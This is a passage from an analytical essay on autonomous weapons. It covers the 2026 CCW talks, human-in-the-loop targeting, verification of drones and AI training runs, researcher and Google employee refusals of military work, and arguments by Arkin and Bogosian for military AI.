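Aguirre also thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place to start. The public disliked them, most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, and no strong industry yet depended on them. A treaty would set at least one limit on what people may delegate to machines, and would show rival powers that each could gain from holding back.

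Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, who help run an online forum where Aguirre published the essay, were not persuaded. Pace saw at least a 30 per cent chance that AGI would first come from scientific or commercial work, which a treaty about warfare might not cover. Aguirre agreed that bodies like the OECD would matter more in that case, but he wanted to prepare for both possibilities. Pace's figure now looks low, since the most capable general models come from companies that sell them to the public. But armed forces now buy the same models, so military interests could still dominate negotiations over them.

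Pace also worried that the treaty would fail. A country with no drug laws can sensibly begin by banning the sale of poison, because everyone knows roughly what poison is. He thought a rule on autonomous weapons would be more like ordering social media companies not to show people fake news, which sounds just as simple but provides no workable test. Habryka added that laws have to be simple and hard to evade, so in some fields it may be impossible to write a useful one. He objected to a campaign that called for new rules without saying where their boundaries should be.

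Aguirre accepted the comparison with fake news and agreed that a ban on fake news would be unworkable, but he thought people trying to find something better might succeed. In his experience, experts on autonomous weapons had come up with plenty of good ideas when they met. He also argued that without a treaty every army will still have some policy on these weapons, whether or not campaigners take part. This answers the suggestion that inaction is neutral, but it doesn't show that a treaty would be better than the armies' own policies, which is what Habryka wanted to see.

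They also disagreed about how one agreement would affect the next. Pace feared that a pointless and burdensome rule would make governments and companies less willing to accept a more important one later. He pointed to fields where researchers treat their regulators as opponents. Aguirre saw no reason to expect this, and thought each agreement would make the next one easier. If forced to choose, he would take a sensible treaty on powerful AI over one on weapons, but he doubted that anyone would have to choose.

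Goodwill is hard to measure, but some governments in the weapons talks have been protecting their civilian technology. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require anyone to share source code or training data, or restrict legitimate research. India warned against stigmatising new technologies. These statements give Pace's worry a little support. However, both countries joined the consensus, and a government that won't show its source code to weapons inspectors would probably refuse to show it to AI inspectors too.

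### What pressing the button is worth

Pace's most concrete objection was to rules that require a human in the loop. He imagined a man in an office who presses "confirm" every time without deeply understanding the trade-offs the system is making, and doubted that having him there changed anything.

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported something close to this in +972, a magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, he wrote that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target and had added nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was reportedly that the target was a man, although the army knew that about one in ten of the program's identifications was wrong. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said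 its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

At 20 seconds each, an officer can approve 100 targets in 33 minutes. How much protection this gives depends on how many of the program's mistakes he catches. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong and *k* the share of wrong proposals that the officer rejects, and suppose he never rejects a correct one. The share of approved targets that are wrong is then

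*e*(1 − *k*) / (1 − *ek*).

When *e* is 10 per cent, an officer who catches nine in ten mistakes reduces the share of wrong targets to 1.1 per cent, while one who catches one in 20 reduces it only to 9.5 per cent. Both officers would satisfy a rule that only requires a human to approve each target.

But an army could measure *k*. It could slip 200 targets it knows are wrong into the queue over several weeks, locked so that nobody can attack them, and count how many the officers approve. If they approve 190, the approval step stops very few mistakes. A treaty could require such tests, or set a minimum time and amount of evidence for each decision. So Pace was right about the button, but his objection is to a weak form of human control, which campaigners for "meaningful" control are also trying to exclude.

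In den Bosch reads the experts' text as covering a weapon that can attack without approval, even if it has an approval button that its crew can switch off. This solves only part of the problem, because the text on this reading still doesn't cover a program like Lavender, as Abraham described it.

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how much a human did in a real attack. The strike leaves the same damage whether an officer thought for ten minutes or pressed the button at once.

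### What states agreed in 2026

The experts had worked since 2024 under a mandate to draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In diplomacy, an "instrument" can be anything from a binding treaty to a political declaration. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the experts reached consensus during the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

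The draft they took into their last session had been stronger. The ICRC listed the parts it wanted to keep, including a prohibition on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. The draft also called for realistic testing, required the weapons to be predictable, traceable and explainable, and set out four measures for putting human judgement and control into practice. It had already lost a provision from December 2025 that would have limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, and it did not ban using them to attack people.

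More text was cut in the final days. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama said the missing material included practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. That guidance could have helped to distinguish a real decision from merely pressing a button. The United States praised the remaining paragraphs on human judgement as a critical advance.

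Some of the gaps concern machines that change. France's list of unsettled subjects included the review of modified systems and limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, and the United States also wanted more time on modifications. AI researchers know these problems well, so the diplomats have postponed a part of the subject where work on AI values would probably help them most.

The Review Conference, which the CCW holds every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Governments had arrived with very different ideas of what the experts should do next:

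| Government | What it asked for in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Formal negotiations on a binding instrument |
| South Africa | A negotiating mandate, within the CCW |
| Switzerland | Negotiations, possibly on a mixture of binding and political rules |
| France | Negotiations if possible, otherwise whatever mandate everyone could accept |
| China | A mandate acceptable to all |
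| India | More time to deliberate, and exchanges on how states apply the agreed elements |
| United States | Several years of work, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| Turkey | No binding instrument, and no step towards one |
| Russia | More discussion, with no new restrictions and each state choosing its own form of human control |

Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying Reuters, reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Human Rights Watch and its partners had asked for a one-year treaty negotiation. They blamed years of stalemate largely on states exploiting the consensus rule, which lets a single government block a decision.

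The compromise gives the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged governments to act on a resolution that 163 states had backed in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

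Supporters of a treaty have another route. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 of the CCW, any state can propose a new protocol in writing, and a negotiating conference must follow if a majority of the members (65 states) agree. By the campaign's count, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Some of them might hesitate over a conference that the major military powers opposed, and South Korea, for one, has stressed the importance of keeping those powers involved. A protocol would also bind only the states that joined it.

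### Practice without a precedent

People on Aguirre's side can take encouragement from the fact that the United States, Russia, China and India have agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. American diplomats said the group had long failed to do this, and the agreement came during a period of wars and rising military spending. The same governments would have to agree on definitions in any treaty on advanced AI. Their lawyers have now spent weeks on questions that would come up again, such as whether a definition should depend on purpose or capability.

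Pace and Habryka could read the same events as support for their doubts. States have talked since 2014, and the current mandate runs to 2028. If this was the easiest case, 14 years of talks with no guarantee of a binding rule is discouraging. Turkey joined the consensus only on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and that even the word "must" refers to duties a state already has. Governments that oppose a future AI treaty have also seen from these talks that delay works well.

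Another critic of Aguirre's essay predicted that AI weapons would stop being an easy case as they became more useful in battle. In 2020 they were still a fairly remote prospect for most armies. By 2026 several armies were relying on AI in wars, and three of the states with the most to lose from strict rules opposed a treaty. This fits the prediction, although Russia gave different reasons in public, arguing that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that existing law was sufficient.

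The claim that talks on autonomous weapons give diplomats useful practice has held up better than the claim that they set a precedent for restraint. Diplomats have practised drafting and learned which forum gives every opponent a veto, so a future negotiator might begin with the few countries that own most of the large data centres. But a precedent for restraint requires a powerful state to give up something it wants, and none has done so over autonomous weapons.

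### Inspecting drones and data centres

How useful weapons talks are as practice also depends on whether inspectors would do similar work in both cases. They could usefully examine a drone's hardware. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and has secretly fitted 2 per cent of them with a forbidden sensor. Inspectors who check 150 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, because 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

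Software is much harder to inspect this way. The army can install the permitted version before the inspectors arrive and the forbidden one after they leave, and the forbidden one may fit on a memory card. The capability test helps a little, since inspectors would only have to find out what a drone could do, not how a crew had used it. But almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent computer could become autonomous after an update, so a strict inspector might have to count them all. One commenter on Aguirre's essay made the related point that universities, farm-equipment makers and delivery companies develop much the same navigation software as arms companies do. Aguirre replied, correctly, that amateurs with a few drones are far less dangerous than major powers in an open arms race, but inspectors would be dealing with the major powers.

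A large training run is easier to notice because it needs so much equipment. If the run takes *C* calculations, and each chip can do *r* calculations a second but works at a fraction *u* of that speed, then finishing in *t* seconds takes

*C* / (*rut*) chips.

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days would need about 145,000 chips, if each can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and works at 40 per cent of that rate. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 200 megawatts, enough for a fair-sized town. Inspectors could look for the building, the power lines and the chip deliveries without reading any source code, which would avoid one of Turkey's objections. Better algorithms would make such inspections harder. If they cut the calculations needed by a factor of ten, the run would take about 14,500 chips, which a determined government might split between several sites.

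Inspectors who count chips can learn how large a training run is, but very little about what the model is for. A data centre training a medical assistant looks the same from outside as one training an agent to direct drones. Adapting the finished model for military use might take a ten-thousandth of the calculations used to train it, which 100 of the same chips could do in about two weeks. An inspection system built for advanced AI could therefore detect a very large unauthorised training run but miss the adaptation of a civilian model for use in a weapon.

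The two kinds of treaty would need largely different inspectors. Weapons may have been the easier subject politically when Aguirre wrote, but a limit on very large training runs would probably be easier to verify. Both kinds of inspectors would still have to learn enough to detect violations without taking away military or commercial secrets, and the CCW talks have given them little practice at that.

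The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, Aguirre's favourite comparison, shows the risk of banning a whole class of weapons without a system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

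## The case for refusing to work on lethal AI

Scientists can refuse to build a weapon before a treaty bans it. In July 2015, a group of AI and robotics researchers argued in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* that most of their colleagues did not want to build autonomous weapons. They compared their field with chemistry and biology, where most scientists "have no interest" in building chemical or biological weapons and have supported the treaties against them.

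The signers asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", but didn't promise to turn down any work themselves. According to Stop Killer Robots, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers had signed by January 2016, along with more than 17,000 other people. The total has since passed 34,000.

### Chemists, biologists and AI researchers

The comparison is partly about a profession's purpose and partly about self-interest. The signers feared that colleagues who built AI weapons would "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI.

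The history is less flattering to chemists than the letter suggests. Fritz Haber, a leading chemist, personally directed Germany's first large chlorine attack in 1915 and won a Nobel Prize a few years later. Chemists came to reject chemical weapons in large part because of what happened after some of them had built the weapons. The Soviet Union also recruited many biologists for its secret weapons programme after the 1972 treaty. So even when a profession can come to see a weapon as disgraceful, a government may need only a small minority of its members to build it.

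AI researchers would also find it harder than chemists to know what to refuse. A chemist asked to make a nerve agent knows what it is for, but a researcher who improves a vision model so that cars can detect cyclists may also have helped drones detect people.

### Complicity in killing

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she could no longer stand working for a company that was going to help kill people. Liguori objected to what her employer was already doing, whereas other AI researchers had recently quit because they feared that AI would turn against humanity.

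Her reason for leaving suggests an argument like this:

1. It is wrong to help people kill unjustly.
2. A company that sells a general-purpose model to an armed force may be helping it to do so.
3. Someone who improves the model makes that help more effective.
4. So she may share responsibility for the killing, even if she never works on a weapon.

Premise 3 doesn't apply equally to everyone at the company. Liguori started out at DeepMind working on AI for routing electricity through the grid, which has little to do with choosing targets. A colleague who trains the model that the Pentagon uses contributes much more directly. If every contribution counted, the cook in the staff canteen would be complicit too, so the argument needs a standard for how direct a contribution has to be. Liguori's view was broader than the argument requires, since she had come to think that the race to deploy general-purpose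 AI agents would do more harm than good.

People who object to being complicit in killing will usually refuse to work on more than autonomous weapons. If software proposes a target and an officer approves it without much thought, the victim's family has the same complaint against everyone who helped as it would if the weapon were autonomous. Someone who objects only to machines making the decision to kill could consistently work on that software.

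### A death for $400

The Future of Life Institute has also argued that small autonomous drones could become weapons of mass destruction. Aguirre's 2020 essay describes one made from a tiny drone, a bullet and smartphone parts, which he thought a factory might eventually produce for $100. Let *c* be the price of a drone, *k* a multiplier for the cost of delivering it, and *s* the share of drones that kill someone. The cost per death is then

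*kc/s*.

Aguirre assumed that delivery would double the $100 cost of each drone and that half the drones would succeed, so each death would cost $400. Killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. He thought that many might fit into a 40-foot shipping container. The container holds about 67 cubic metres, which leaves each drone about a third of a litre, roughly the volume of a drinks can, and that is a tight fit for rotors, a battery, a camera and a charge.

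A commenter on the essay doubted most of these assumptions. Drones at that price flew only about 100 metres, and those that could fly a few kilometres cost several hundred dollars or more. Most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles, and the first explosions would warn the others. If a suitable drone costs $1,000 and one in ten kills somebody, the cost per death is $20,000, and killing 100,000 people takes a million drones and $2 billion.

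The $400 figure therefore looks like a best case for the attacker. But a government could afford $2 billion, and Aguirre agreed that small states were a greater danger than terrorists. The commenter's point that building hundreds of thousands of drones would be a major industrial project is also less reassuring now that Russia and Ukraine have built millions of them, though people pilot most of those.

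The number of people an attack would need also matters more than its price. A dictator who wants to kill 100,000 people with rifles needs thousands of soldiers who are willing to shoot. With autonomous drones, he might need a few dozen technicians. The engineers who design the weapon would then be among the last people whose refusal could hinder him. This is a strong reason to refuse work on small drones that hunt people, but no reason to refuse work on a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Aguirre thought such defences very probably shouldn't be banned.

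### Harm to open research

AI researchers also have a professional reason to worry. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that once armies depend on autonomous weapons, governments will treat machine learning and robotics as defence technology, and may then censor papers, refuse visas and restrict travel, as some did with nuclear scientists. The United States had already barred some Chinese researchers.

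Simmons-Edler and colleagues think such restrictions would do great damage without stopping the weapons. They give the example of the V-Bat, an American military drone that can fly in swarms. Its onboard computer performs about 100 trillion operations a second, far below the 4,800 trillion at which American export controls then began. They also cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who led China's rocket programme after the United States expelled him early in the Cold War.

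However, they would let universities keep military funding and oversee it as they already oversee industry funding, with ethics training and clear rules about which projects are acceptable. They also concede that fully autonomous weapons might become necessary as a deterrent if an aggressive power built ones that nothing else could counter. Their argument supports refusing some projects, particularly those that would put large general-purpose models into weapons. It may not support refusing all military projects, because a government that can't find volunteers might take closer control of the field.

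### The pledge of 2018

Three years after the open letter, researchers went beyond asking governments to act. Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised not to take part in or support developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and called on governments to pass laws against them. At the launch, the Future of Life Institute (2018) counted more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90. Signers included Elon Musk, Google DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. By August 2026 the pledge had 5,218 signatures.

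The promise covers only autonomous weapons, so a signer can work on software that proposes targets to an officer. What counts as "support" is also unclear. Google and Musk's company xAI now have agreements that let the Pentagon use their models for classified work. Neither agreement clearly breaks the promise, because a general-purpose model isn't a weapon, but a signer who sells one for classified military use has to trust the buyer not to use it in autonomous weapons.

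### The boycott of KAIST

A few months before the pledge, researchers had tried to influence a single laboratory. KAIST, a leading South Korean university, had opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and the Korean press had reported that it would join the competition to develop autonomous arms. Conn (2018) reports in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* that more than 50 researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott on 4 April 2018. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, organised the boycott, and the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

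The 56 signers called off the boycott on 9 April, after five days. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, had said that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on such weapons. The centre stayed open. Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* reported that Shin described its work as logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. The Korea Times (2018) was more sceptical, reporting that navigation for an unmanned submarine was one of the centre's four main tasks and that Walsh still had questions that Shin hadn't answered in his letter.

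KAIST has since done more military work. In 2023 it opened a centre with Hanwha Aerospace to develop self-driving military vehicles, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*. In 2025 it agreed to set up another centre with the missile maker LIG Nex1. The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate* reports that the two were already researching military swarms together, including interception and combat that combines crewed and uncrewed systems.

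None of this clearly breaks Shin's promise, because people could keep meaningful control over all of it. But the settlement, as announced, included no inspections, so outsiders can't easily check whether they do. The boycott was quick, took little effort, and won the assurance its organisers had demanded about one kind of weapon. It didn't reduce the university's military research, but the organisers hadn't asked for that.

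### Google's employees

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven analyse drone footage. The company said the work was for "non-offensive purposes", but thousands of employees objected and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to make weapons (*Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*, Bloomberg, in The Straits Times).

Google removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. The blog post explaining the change, which Hassabis co-wrote, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Employees appealed twice more, in early 2026 and on 27 April. The table combines IBTimes UK's figure for 2018 with the 2026 figures from The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

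| Date | Signers | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 4,000 | Stop working on Maven | Google didn't renew the contract and pledged not to make weapons |
| Early 2026 | More than 900 | Support Anthropic's red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Google later agreed to wording on both that some lawyers consider unenforceable |
| 27 April 2026 | More than 600 | Refuse all classified military work | Google signed a classified agreement the same day |

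The April demand was much wider than the earlier ones because its signers thought a narrower one couldn't work. On a classified network, Google's staff can't see what the Pentagon does with a model. The signers therefore called refusing all classified work "the only way to guarantee" that Google wouldn't become associated with harms such as autonomous weapons, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. NewsGhana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access*, which counted only 560 of the signers, reported that about two-fifths worked at DeepMind.

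This is a good argument about what engineers can know. An engineer who wants to help with military logistics but not with targeting needs someone she trusts to tell her which is which. But the argument also rules out classified work that most of the signers might approve of, such as finding faults in the software of a missile warning system.

The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". It describes the models as "not intended for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that using them that way would not breach the contract. The Decoder reports that Google gets no veto over lawful operations and has agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

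Several people have left since then. A Google director resigned in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). In July the researcher Alex Turner described in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he had tried to stop the deal from inside. He had lobbied senior colleagues and drafted red lines and oversight rules for government contracts, but by his account nobody at the company evaluated them. In October the BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had left or were preparing to leave, according to EconoTimes (*Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

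It is hard to be sure why employees won in 2018 and lost in 2026. Far fewer people signed the second time, and they asked for more. Google's rivals had already signed classified agreements, and the Pentagon had just excluded Anthropic for insisting on limits, so refusing would have looked riskier. Employees may still have some influence over particular projects. According to records that Bloomberg saw, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although the company officially cited a lack of resources.

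### How many researchers object

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a survey of 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The survey is a better guide to what the average researcher thinks than petitions, which attract people who already agree with them. Respondents were overwhelmingly opposed to researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but much less opposed to other military work, especially on logistics.

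That fits the narrow wording of the pledge better than it fits the broad demand Google's employees made in April 2026. But the researchers answered in 2019, before the war in Ukraine and before armed forces used language models, and their views may have changed in either direction. They also did not have to give up anything to state their opposition in a survey, whereas Liguori gave up her job.

The public seems to lean the same way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite an Ipsos poll from 2020–21 in which about 61 per cent of adults across 28 countries opposed the use of fully autonomous weapons. India was the only country with a majority in favour.

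### If someone else will do the work

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who badly needs a job. A colleague can get him one at a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he says no, the job will go to a man without his scruples who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. AI researchers who refuse military work hear much the same objection, that the weapon will exist anyway and refusing only leaves it to people who care less.

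The numbers favour the objection. Suppose a project needs *k* engineers and *N* people are able to do the work. Refusal stops the project only if the share who refuse is greater than

1 − *k/N*.

If an army needs 50 engineers and 10,000 are capable of the work, more than 99.5 per cent of them have to refuse before it runs short. In support of this, Simmons-Edler and colleagues judge that the engineering talent needed to build autonomous weapons is neither scarce nor restricted.

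Few companies can supply the most capable language models, so one company's refusal should matter more than one engineer's. But even if there were only eight suppliers, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all eight refused would be 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, to use AI on classified networks.

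People who refuse can answer that they at least make the work slower and more expensive. If a weapon would wrongly kill five people a month, and replacing its best engineer delays it by four months, her refusal spares 20 people, provided her replacement doesn't make the weapon worse. Effects like this are plausible when someone has a rare skill, but there is little evidence of them. Maven continued after Google left and became, in Bloomberg's words, "the heart of how America makes war". The Pentagon dropped Anthropic in February 2026, OpenAI signed a classified deal soon afterwards, and Google followed in April. Google's pledge probably kept some of its engineers away from weapons for almost seven years, but nobody seems to have measured whether it delayed any of the Pentagon's weapons.

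The case for a norm is better, though still mixed. If one company's refusal makes the next company's more likely, by making the work look shameful or the refusal look normal, eight refusals are more likely than they would be if each company decided independently. Shin adopted the 56 foreign professors' own phrase, "meaningful human control", within days, though he could have ignored them. Companies evidently still think they have to endorse limits on these weapons, since even while signing the 2026 agreement, Google said it remained committed to a "consensus" against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

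However, the norm has become weaker. Google once promised not to make weapons at all. It now states an intention about autonomous ones, in a contract that lets the government decide how to use the model. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, points out that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily put a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The norm seems to influence what companies and universities promise, but it hasn't stopped companies from conceding more when a powerful customer wanted it.

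George could also say that he doesn't want to make these weapons, even if refusing won't change the outcome, just as he wouldn't help with a murder that was going to happen anyway. Williams used the case to argue against the view that only consequences matter, saying that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. This argument makes no prediction, so evidence about replacement can't refute it, but it also can't show that refusing protects anybody. If George's replacement is careless and the weapon kills more people as a result, those people will have died because George refused.

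Avoiding complicity is also harder for an AI researcher than for George, who can turn down the weapons job and take one at a paint factory. A researcher at a company that sells one general-purpose model to everyone may have no equivalent choice. Turner asks how someone who signed the 2018 pledge can remain at DeepMind. One possible answer is that the pledge covers only autonomous weapons, which the company says it doesn't support. That would satisfy some signers, but it doesn't help someone who objects to taking any part in killing. She would have to leave, and the Pentagon could keep using any of her methods that were already in the model.

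## The case for taking part in military AI

Ronald Arkin worked on his ethical governor because he believed that robots could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. People who favour military work often conflate this belief with the claims that rivals will build autonomous weapons anyway and that somebody who understands AI has to help limit them. The three claims support different kinds of work. Arkin's is a reason to build weapons if they would be safer than soldiers. The claim about rivals is a reason to build them for one side, even if they are no safer. The claim about limits may not be a reason to build weapons at all.

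### Robots without fear or revenge

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the law of war amid the horror of battle, even after training. He relies heavily on a 2006 report by the US Army's surgeon general about soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating non-combatants, defined as unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, while 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

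A robot wouldn't be angry, and it could also wait longer before shooting. Suppose a man at a checkpoint reaches into his coat. A soldier may shoot him because waiting could get the soldier killed. A robot can wait to see whether the man takes out a pistol or his papers, because the army can replace a robot. Arkin adds that people under stress bend new information to fit what they already expect, which may partly explain why an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He thinks engineers can build robots without this weakness.

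Some of these advantages don't depend on a machine choosing the target. A pilot who controls a drone from Nevada is in no danger, so she can wait as long as a robot can before firing. Arkin reasonably worries that such pilots become numb to killing, but numbness is a different fault from the fear and rage he wants to remove. He also suggests that robots could watch soldiers and report their crimes. That might do a lot of good, since so many soldiers would not report a comrade, but an unarmed robot with a camera could do it.

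There are also no comparable figures for robots. The survey's 10 per cent refers to kicking people and damaging property rather than to wrongful attacks, and a robot that avoids such conduct may still bomb the wrong house.

Arkin thinks that if robots turned out to obey the law better than soldiers, armies might have a moral duty to use them. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's view that armies have such a duty to use precision-guided munitions in cities. He finds it contradictory that the organisation called for a ban on autonomous weapons before research had shown whether they would protect civilians better. But Human Rights Watch can consistently hold both views, because a person still chooses a guided bomb's target.

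Arkin's proposal is fairly modest. In a later debate, he said he was "not Pro" autonomous weapons and would limit them to intense wars between states and to special missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the edge of a demilitarised zone. The demilitarised zone is probably the easiest to justify, since nobody should be in it. Clearing rooms seems an odd choice, because the next room may contain a family. Robert Sparrow, who made the argument from the responsibility gap, concedes in *Robots and respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, though he still thinks such targeting is wrong.

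### Fewer deaths in each war, but perhaps more wars

Kyle Bogosian, who had served in an artillery unit, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people should not campaign against autonomous weapons. He disclosed that he had just started on a research proposal for the US Army, but said he had formed his opinions before then. In a longer review, he considered accidents, escalation, arms races, repression and other issues. He concluded that autonomous weapons were more likely to be a good development than a bad one, though he accepted that someone could reasonably be neutral.

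His best argument is about the fear that leaders who risk no soldiers will start more wars. Let *c* be the share of war deaths that are civilian. If machines replaced every soldier, each war would kill only *c* times as many people as before, so total deaths would rise only if wars became more than

1/*c*

times as frequent. He looked at a range of recent wars and took *c* to be about a half, which means that wars would have to more than double. If *c* were three-quarters, they would have to increase by more than a third. He also points out that the same fear would count against body armour, which nobody wants to ban.

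But the formula assumes that both sides use machines. Bogosian's figures for deaths in the Iraq War are 4,800 for the coalition, 35,000 for Iraqi combatants and 100,000 for Iraqi civilians. If the coalition alone had sent machines, it would have avoided 4,800 deaths out of about 140,000, and an increase of less than 4 per cent in the number of such wars would cancel the saving. Bogosian accepts that the fear of more wars makes more sense for Western interventions than for wars between equals. But he argues that long stabilisation campaigns do good at least half the time, so more willingness to fight them might not be bad. People who disagree with that judgment about foreign policy have little reason to accept his conclusion for this sort of war.

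Bogosian also argues that armies won't adopt a machine until it can tell their own uniforms from the enemy's, and that a machine able to do this could also tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes. But an army can identify its own soldiers by giving them radio beacons, which it can't do for villagers, and many fighters don't wear uniforms.

His treatment of accidents is more careful. He reports that the Phalanx, the automatic gun on warships, has killed two people by accident. Four ships that carried it lost 71 of roughly 1,000 crew in attacks and collisions. He estimates that guns with human crews would have put 36 more people aboard those ships, and that about 2.5 of them would have died. The difference between 2 and 2.5 deaths is far too small to support a conclusion, and we can learn little about drones that hunt people from a gun that shoots at missiles. Still, he is right to count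 the people a machine keeps out of danger.

He thinks critics should worry less about accidents and more about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. Soldiers helped revolutions in Sudan and Armenia by breaking with the government, and machines built to obey a ruler wouldn't do that. For now, he would support a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to target their own country's people. So even a defender of these weapons wants them to have at least one value that no commander can override, though a dictator buying them would presumably ask the supplier to leave it out.

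### Evidence from Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators launched the drones towards a petrol station and had no radio link to them afterwards. The drone's software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks of the kind its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed and struck the wall of an apartment building, killing three people, including a 19-year-old accounting student. Kateryna Bondar, of the think tank CSIS, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

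Arkin's comparison between robots and soldiers leaves out the people who launch the robot, who can be as vengeful or careless as before. The drone had no fear or anger, but this didn't help the people beside the wall, because its operators had sent it to a petrol station in a city. A more accurate drone would have blown up the fuel tanks.

One strike isn't enough to calculate an error rate, however. Investigators could establish what happened partly because the drone's computer was unencrypted. To compare machines with pilots, researchers would need to know how many attacks each had made in similar places and how many civilians each had killed. Nobody seems to have published such figures.

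The most quoted numbers are about autonomous navigation. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's finding that it raises the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* attributes this mainly to the drones not needing constant manual control or a stable radio link, which jamming can break.

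This could spare some bystanders. If a share *h* of drones hit, an army can expect

(1 − *h*)/*h*

misses for each hit. That is 5.7 misses when *h* is 15 per cent and 0.33 when it is 75 per cent, so if every miss is equally dangerous, the danger for each target destroyed falls by a factor of 17. But an army that needs fewer drones for each target can attack more targets. The figures also count hits on the chosen target, whether or not it was the right one. And they come from interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, as The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* makes clear.

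A person usually picks the target for these drones, and the software only takes over for the last part of the flight. Under the Pentagon's definition, that makes them semi-autonomous. Even a perfect hit rate would be evidence that the guidance software works, not that a machine should make the decision to kill.

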